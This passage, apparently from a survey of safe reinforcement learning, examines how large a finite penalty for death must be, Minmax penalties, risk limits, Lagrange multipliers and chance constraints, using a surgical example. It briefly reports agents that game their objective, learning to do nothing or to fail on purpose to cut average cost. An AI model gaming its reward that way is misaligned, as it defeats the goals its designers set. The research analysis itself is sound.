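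Ranked rewards with a finite number of levels fail if there is an endless list of harms, each so much worse than the last that no number of the milder harms could equal it. Each harm then needs its own level, so a designer with three levels can rank only three such harms.

The mathematical theories raise a similar problem. Alexander builds endless lists of theories, each list building on the one before, and two levels of reward can rank them. Theory xᵢ gets (0, i), y gets (1, 0), and the theories on the list that builds on y get (1, 1), (1, 2) and so on. A theory stronger than every theory on these lists would need a third level, unless the designer accepted shrinking gaps between rewards. Logicians can continue the construction past any fixed number of levels.

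The designer of a medical agent might need only three levels, for death, permanent disability and everything else. But each additional level makes the lowest reward less likely to affect the agent's choice. The agent would consider pain or recovery time only if the treatments tied on both the risk of death and the risk of disability.

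## Finite penalties that are large enough, and limits on risk

A designer who ranks rewards still has to choose a tolerance, so defenders of ordinary rewards can question whether ranking helps. In many tasks, they can also calculate a finite penalty for death that leads to the same choices as a strict safety-first rule.

### How large M has to be

Suppose a task has finitely many policies. Policy i leads to death with probability pᵢ and has an expected return of bᵢ from everything else, so its value is bᵢ − Mpᵢ. The safest policy, s, is better than a riskier policy i if:

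M > (bᵢ − bₛ)/(pᵢ − pₛ)

Let B be the largest difference between any two policies' returns without the penalty, and δ the smallest non-zero difference between any two policies' risks. A safer policy has a higher value than a riskier one if the penalty exceeds the riskier policy's advantage in return divided by the difference in their risks. This ratio is at most B/δ, so any penalty above B/δ makes the safest policy optimal. If several policies tie for safest, the penalty lowers their values equally, and the agent chooses the one with the highest return without the penalty.

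Operation A has a return of 9.9 excluding the penalty and a 1% risk of incurring it. Operation B has a return of 49 and a 2% risk. The agent chooses A if the penalty M is greater than 39.1/0.01 = 3,910. At M = 4,000, for example, the expected return is −30.1 for A and −31 for B.

Randomising doesn't change this, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the operations gets the average of their values, which is lower than the better of the two. With discounting, however, pᵢ becomes a discounted probability, so a policy that merely postpones death can count as the safest.

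The bound is hard to compute in large tasks. A task with 100 states and two actions in each has about 10³⁰ deterministic policies, so nobody can find δ by listing them all.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result for deterministic systems, in which an action in a given state always has the same effect. If the rewards are bounded, some finite penalty, and any larger one, makes the agent avoid failure wherever it can while still earning the best return available to a safe agent. They note that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. Their result concerns failures that an agent can avoid with certainty, which may be possible for a walking robot but not for a surgeon.

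*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) examines agents that earn a bonus for keeping their actions varied, as many modern algorithms require. For these agents, a large enough penalty reduces the risk of unsafe behaviour below any chosen level, but does not guarantee complete safety.

### Calculating the penalty from the task

Geraud Nangue Tasse and colleagues looked for the smallest penalty that makes an agent minimise its probability of reaching an unsafe state, whatever rewards the task offers. They call it the Minmax penalty. *ROSARL* (2023) gives this formula for the reward at an unsafe state:

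(R_min − R_max) × D/C

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. The diameter D is the longest average time any policy takes to finish. The controllability C is the smallest non-zero difference that the choice of policy can make to the probability of ending safely. The formula is a version of B/δ, where B is (R_max − R_min) × D, an upper bound on the difference in returns, and δ is C.

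Operations A and B take one step and give a survivor a reward of 10 or 50, so the formula gives a penalty of −40/0.01 = −4,000. This is slightly harsher than necessary, because the agent already chooses A at M = 3,950. The example therefore contradicts the 2023 paper's claim that the formula is exact and that any milder penalty leads to unsafe behaviour.

*ROSARL*, a poster with the same title by Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), claims only that D and C set bounds on the Minmax penalty. It adds that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does so quickly in every case.

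Their learning algorithm does not use D or C. The agent tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state, and uses the difference as the penalty whenever it enters an unsafe state. Penalties lower the estimates for dangerous states, which can make the next penalty larger.

The learned penalty was first tested on a grid where the agent starts next to lava and must reach a goal. It was compared over 70 runs with fixed penalties from 0 to 5. Large fixed penalties slowed learning, small ones led the agent into the lava, and the learned penalty was a good compromise. When random actions replaced the agent's choices up to half the time, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes, but still fell into the lava more often.

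In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without touching any hazard, and a collision ended the attempt. The researchers compared their method, which adds a learned penalty to the standard algorithm TRPO, with TRPO alone and with two algorithms that limit the expected cost of collisions, here to zero. The other three algorithms earned high returns but collided often, while the researchers' method collided far less and earned somewhat less. When collisions no longer ended the attempt, which breaks the theory's assumptions, the method was still safer than the others but had difficulty earning rewards.

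*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the same rule as working with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adding no settings to tune. But the rule estimates something like B and never divides by δ. If the agent's estimates start at 0 in the choice between operations A and B, they mostly stay between 0 and 50, so the penalty is about 50. This is far below 3,910, and the agent chooses operation B. The rule suits tasks like the lava grid better, because a careless policy there is much more likely to end in disaster than a careful one.

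The theory also treats all unsafe states as equally bad. *ROSARL* suggests giving lesser harms a fraction of the penalty, so that breaking a vase is penalized less than hitting a baby, but someone would then have to choose that fraction.

### When no fixed penalty is enough

If an agent can choose from a continuous range of doses, two risks can be arbitrarily close and δ is zero. Suppose a dose x between 0 and 1 adds 40x to the benefit and 0.01x² to the risk of death. The safest dose is 0, but for any M above 2,000 the agent's best dose is 2,000/M, which is 0.5 at M = 4,000 and 0.002 at M = 1,000,000. It never reaches 0 because the benefit grows in proportion to x, while the risk grows in proportion to x² and is much smaller at very low doses.

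If the added risk were 0.01x instead, any M above 4,000 would lead to a dose of 0, even though δ is still zero. With a continuous range of doses, every finite penalty therefore fails only if the extra benefit per unit of extra risk has no upper limit.

Even then, a large penalty keeps the agent close to the safest choice. If a policy is optimal at penalty M, its risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most B/M. With B = 40 and M = 4 million, the extra risk is at most one in 100,000. This bound seems more useful than B/δ, because a designer can apply it without knowing δ. But the designer has to decide how much extra risk is acceptable.

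The same problem arises when an agent works in tasks its designer has never seen. However large the penalty M is, some task may offer 39.1 points for an extra risk smaller than 39.1/M. With M = 1,000,000, the agent would accept any extra risk below about one in 26,000 for those points.

B may also have no limit. In Balogh's simulation, the agent earns 3 points of thanks for bringing someone water. If it loses c points for neglecting that person, it will neglect them whenever its own task earns more than 3 + c points. For penalties of 1, 10 and 1,000 points, the thresholds are 4, 13 and 1,003.

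Balogh's Proposition 1 covers this case in general. It considers rules that convert each action's value to the agent into a score, after which the agent takes the action with the highest score. Some actions are permitted and the rest are forbidden. The agent always makes a permitted choice if and only if no forbidden action can ever score as high as the best permitted one. Several results follow:

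- If values can be any real numbers, subtracting a fixed penalty from forbidden actions fails, because a forbidden action's value can exceed any penalty.
- If permitted actions keep their values as scores, forbidden actions must score −∞.
- If all values lie between −50 and 50, a penalty works if and only if it is above 100. This is B/δ with B = 100 and δ = 1, since an action is either forbidden or not.

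In Balogh, the agent uses −∞ only to compare actions and never averages it into a learned value, so it does not cause the breakdown described earlier.

A finite rule can also work when values are unlimited. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) maps any real number to a number between 0 and 1. If a forbidden action of value t scores σ(t) and a permitted one scores 1 + σ(t), every permitted action scores higher than every forbidden one. For example, a permitted action worth 0 scores 1.5, while a forbidden one worth a million scores less than 1. So real numbers are enough here, provided that the agent knows which actions are forbidden. The rule doesn't settle the choice between operations A and B, because both can kill.

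Most designers use bounded rewards, and discounting then limits B. Without discounting, even small rewards can add up without limit, as in the two-button task. Alcaraz's main reason for counting rule violations separately is that, with unbounded rewards, an agent might otherwise break a rule for a very high reward.

### What large penalties do to training

A penalty that is large enough in theory can still make learning very slow. Suppose an agent estimates the expected return of two operations by averaging results, with benefits of 10 and 50 as before. The table shows roughly how many patients per operation the agent needs to rank the two operations correctly with 95% probability.

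| Penalty M | Risks of 1% and 2%: finding the safer operation | Both risks 1%: finding the more beneficial operation |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1.6 million | 550 |
| 10,000 | 2,200 | 3,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 800 | 34 million |

At M = 4,000, the first two operations differ by only 0.9 points, which chance deaths easily hide. At M = 1,000,000, the agent finds the safer operation quickly, but a few chance deaths outweigh any difference in benefit. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. Judging by the table, a penalty somewhat above that minimum seems better.

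Experiments with simulated robots and crowds have found that a penalty can be too small or too large. In *OptLayer* (2017), a robot arm with a collision penalty of 20 never learned to avoid collisions. With a penalty of 1,000 it collided less, but the penalty discouraged exploration. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) found that simulated pedestrians reached their destinations most reliably with a collision penalty of about 0.05, and did worse with much larger or smaller ones.

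In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), standard training did not converge when the penalty weight on constraint violations was above 1. A weight of 0.1 led to the fewest violations, but the controller still broke its constraints 67.0% of the time, compared with 82.8% without a penalty. *CSPO* (2026) explains that large penalties can make the estimated direction of improvement much noisier and the resulting behaviour too cautious.

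An agent may even stop acting, which *RLVP* (2026) calls the inaction trap. If every attempt at a task fails, the penalties may be the only signal to learn from, and the easiest way to avoid them is to do nothing. Agents trained on penalties alone had a success rate of zero in every run. A surgical agent could likewise learn never to operate if its reward ignored what happens to untreated patients.

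Larger penalties do not reliably make agents safer. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) raised a collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 and 10, with ten training runs for each. The agent's distance from the obstacles improved only partially and unreliably, though an even larger penalty might have helped more. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Q-learning was generally less safe without extra protection, despite a strong penalty, because frequent rewards outweighed the rarer bad outcomes.

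### Limits on the risk of death

A designer can avoid choosing M by setting a limit on risk instead. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises its expected return among the policies whose expected cost stays within a limit. If the cost is 1 for a death and 0 otherwise, without discounting, the expected cost is the probability of death. The choice between the two operations then depends on the limit:

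| Limit on the risk of death | Best policy | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None satisfies the limit | – |
| 1% | Operation A | 9.9 |
| 1.5% | A or B, by the toss of a coin | 29.45 |
| 2% | Operation B | 49 |

The coin toss is optimal because it uses the whole allowance, but few hospitals would choose operations this way. An agent that could not randomise would have to choose A at a limit of 1.5%. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) notes that algorithms can efficiently find the best randomised policy under a limit on expected cost, but that finding the best policy without randomness is NP-hard.

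*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that a risk limit above zero misstates the goal when violations are unacceptable, as with robots that work near people. But a limit of zero would rule out all surgery, since every operation carries some risk.

### The multiplier is a penalty

A common way to solve a constrained MDP is to attach a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, to the risk. The agent then maximises:

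return − λ × (risk − limit)

For a given λ, the term λ × limit is the same for every policy, so it has no effect on the choice. What remains is return − λ × risk, which is the original task with a penalty for death of M = λ. The algorithm adjusts λ after each round of learning. Yang and colleagues use this rule in LexiSafe, with a step size ν:

new λ = max{0, λ + ν × (cost − limit)}

Suppose the limit is 1.5%, ν is 10,000 and λ starts at 0. The agent chooses operation B, which exceeds the limit by 0.5 percentage points, so λ rises by 50 each round. After 79 rounds λ reaches 3,950, and the agent switches to A. The risk is now below the limit, so λ falls to 3,900 and the agent switches back to B. It then alternates between the two operations, with an average risk of 1.5%, while λ moves back and forth across 3,910, the value we calculated earlier as B/δ.

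Such swings make training harder. Yang and colleagues write that methods with multipliers are often unstable. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) write in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* that these methods need intricate reward design and tuning. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) points out that neither a hand-picked penalty nor a learned multiplier guarantees a policy without violations.

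The form of the penalty matters too. A multiplier adds the same penalty for every unit of excess risk. If the penalty instead grows with the square of the excess, a small violation adds almost no penalty. *CSPO* notes that smooth penalties like this one typically match the limit exactly only as their coefficient goes to infinity.

The algorithm now finds the penalty, but somebody still has to choose the limit that determines it. With a limit of 1.5%, the penalty for a death is 3,910 points. With a limit of 2%, operation B meets the limit without any penalty, so λ stays at 0 and differences in risk below the limit don't affect the agent's choice. Like a tolerance, a limit lets the agent take all of the allowed risk for even a tiny benefit.

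The implied penalty for death also varies between tasks with the same limit. If operation B's benefit were 100 instead of 50, the multiplier at 1.5% would be 8,810. A hospital that set the same limit for both versions of the operation could gain 4,900 points for every death it allowed in the group with a benefit of 100 instead of the group with a benefit of 50, with the same total number of deaths.

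A limit is still easier to discuss than M, because doctors can compare a probability with surgical records. Patients can also say how much risk they would accept, as they did in the surveys described earlier. But their answers depend on the benefit, while a fixed limit stays the same whatever the benefit is.

### Chance constraints

A chance constraint limits the probability that something goes wrong at any point. For death, this is the same as the limit above, since a patient can die only once, but the two differ for harms that can recur. An average of 0.1 complications per patient might mean that one patient in ten has one complication, or that one in a hundred has ten.

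*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) addresses a side effect of such limits. Standard methods minimise the average cost of all runs, including failures. If failed runs have a low cost, the agent can reduce the average by failing on purpose as often as the limit allows. In the paper's smallest example, one action has zero cost but always fails, while another has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required success rate is 25%, the standard solution chooses each action half the time, although always choosing the second would raise the success rate to 50%.

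The same could happen in medicine if an agent minimised the cost of care, because a patient who dies early needs no further treatment. Schmid and colleagues therefore count only the costs of safe runs. Their agent keeps a running total of its costs, and an extra decision at the end of each run determines whether that run counts towards both the cost and the required success rate. This turns the problem into an ordinary constrained MDP.

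They tested the method on a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target safely at least 60% of the time. The standard policy sometimes gave up and otherwise took a long, safe route. Across 1,000 simulations, its successful runs had an average cost of 21.8, compared with 19.7 under the new method. The new method ignores the costs of failed runs, so those costs can be high. Ignoring them makes sense for a crashed aircraft, whose fuel bill hardly matters, but a patient's suffering before death should presumably still count.

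Chance constraints are also hard to satisfy exactly. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm for a broad class of limits, including chance constraints. It finds a policy whose return is at least as high as that of any policy within the limit, but the policy may exceed the limit by a small amount ε. McMahan also proved that no efficient algorithm can offer a better guarantee unless all NP problems can be solved efficiently. With a 1% limit on patient deaths and an ε of 0.1 percentage points, the algorithm may return a policy that kills 1.1% of patients.
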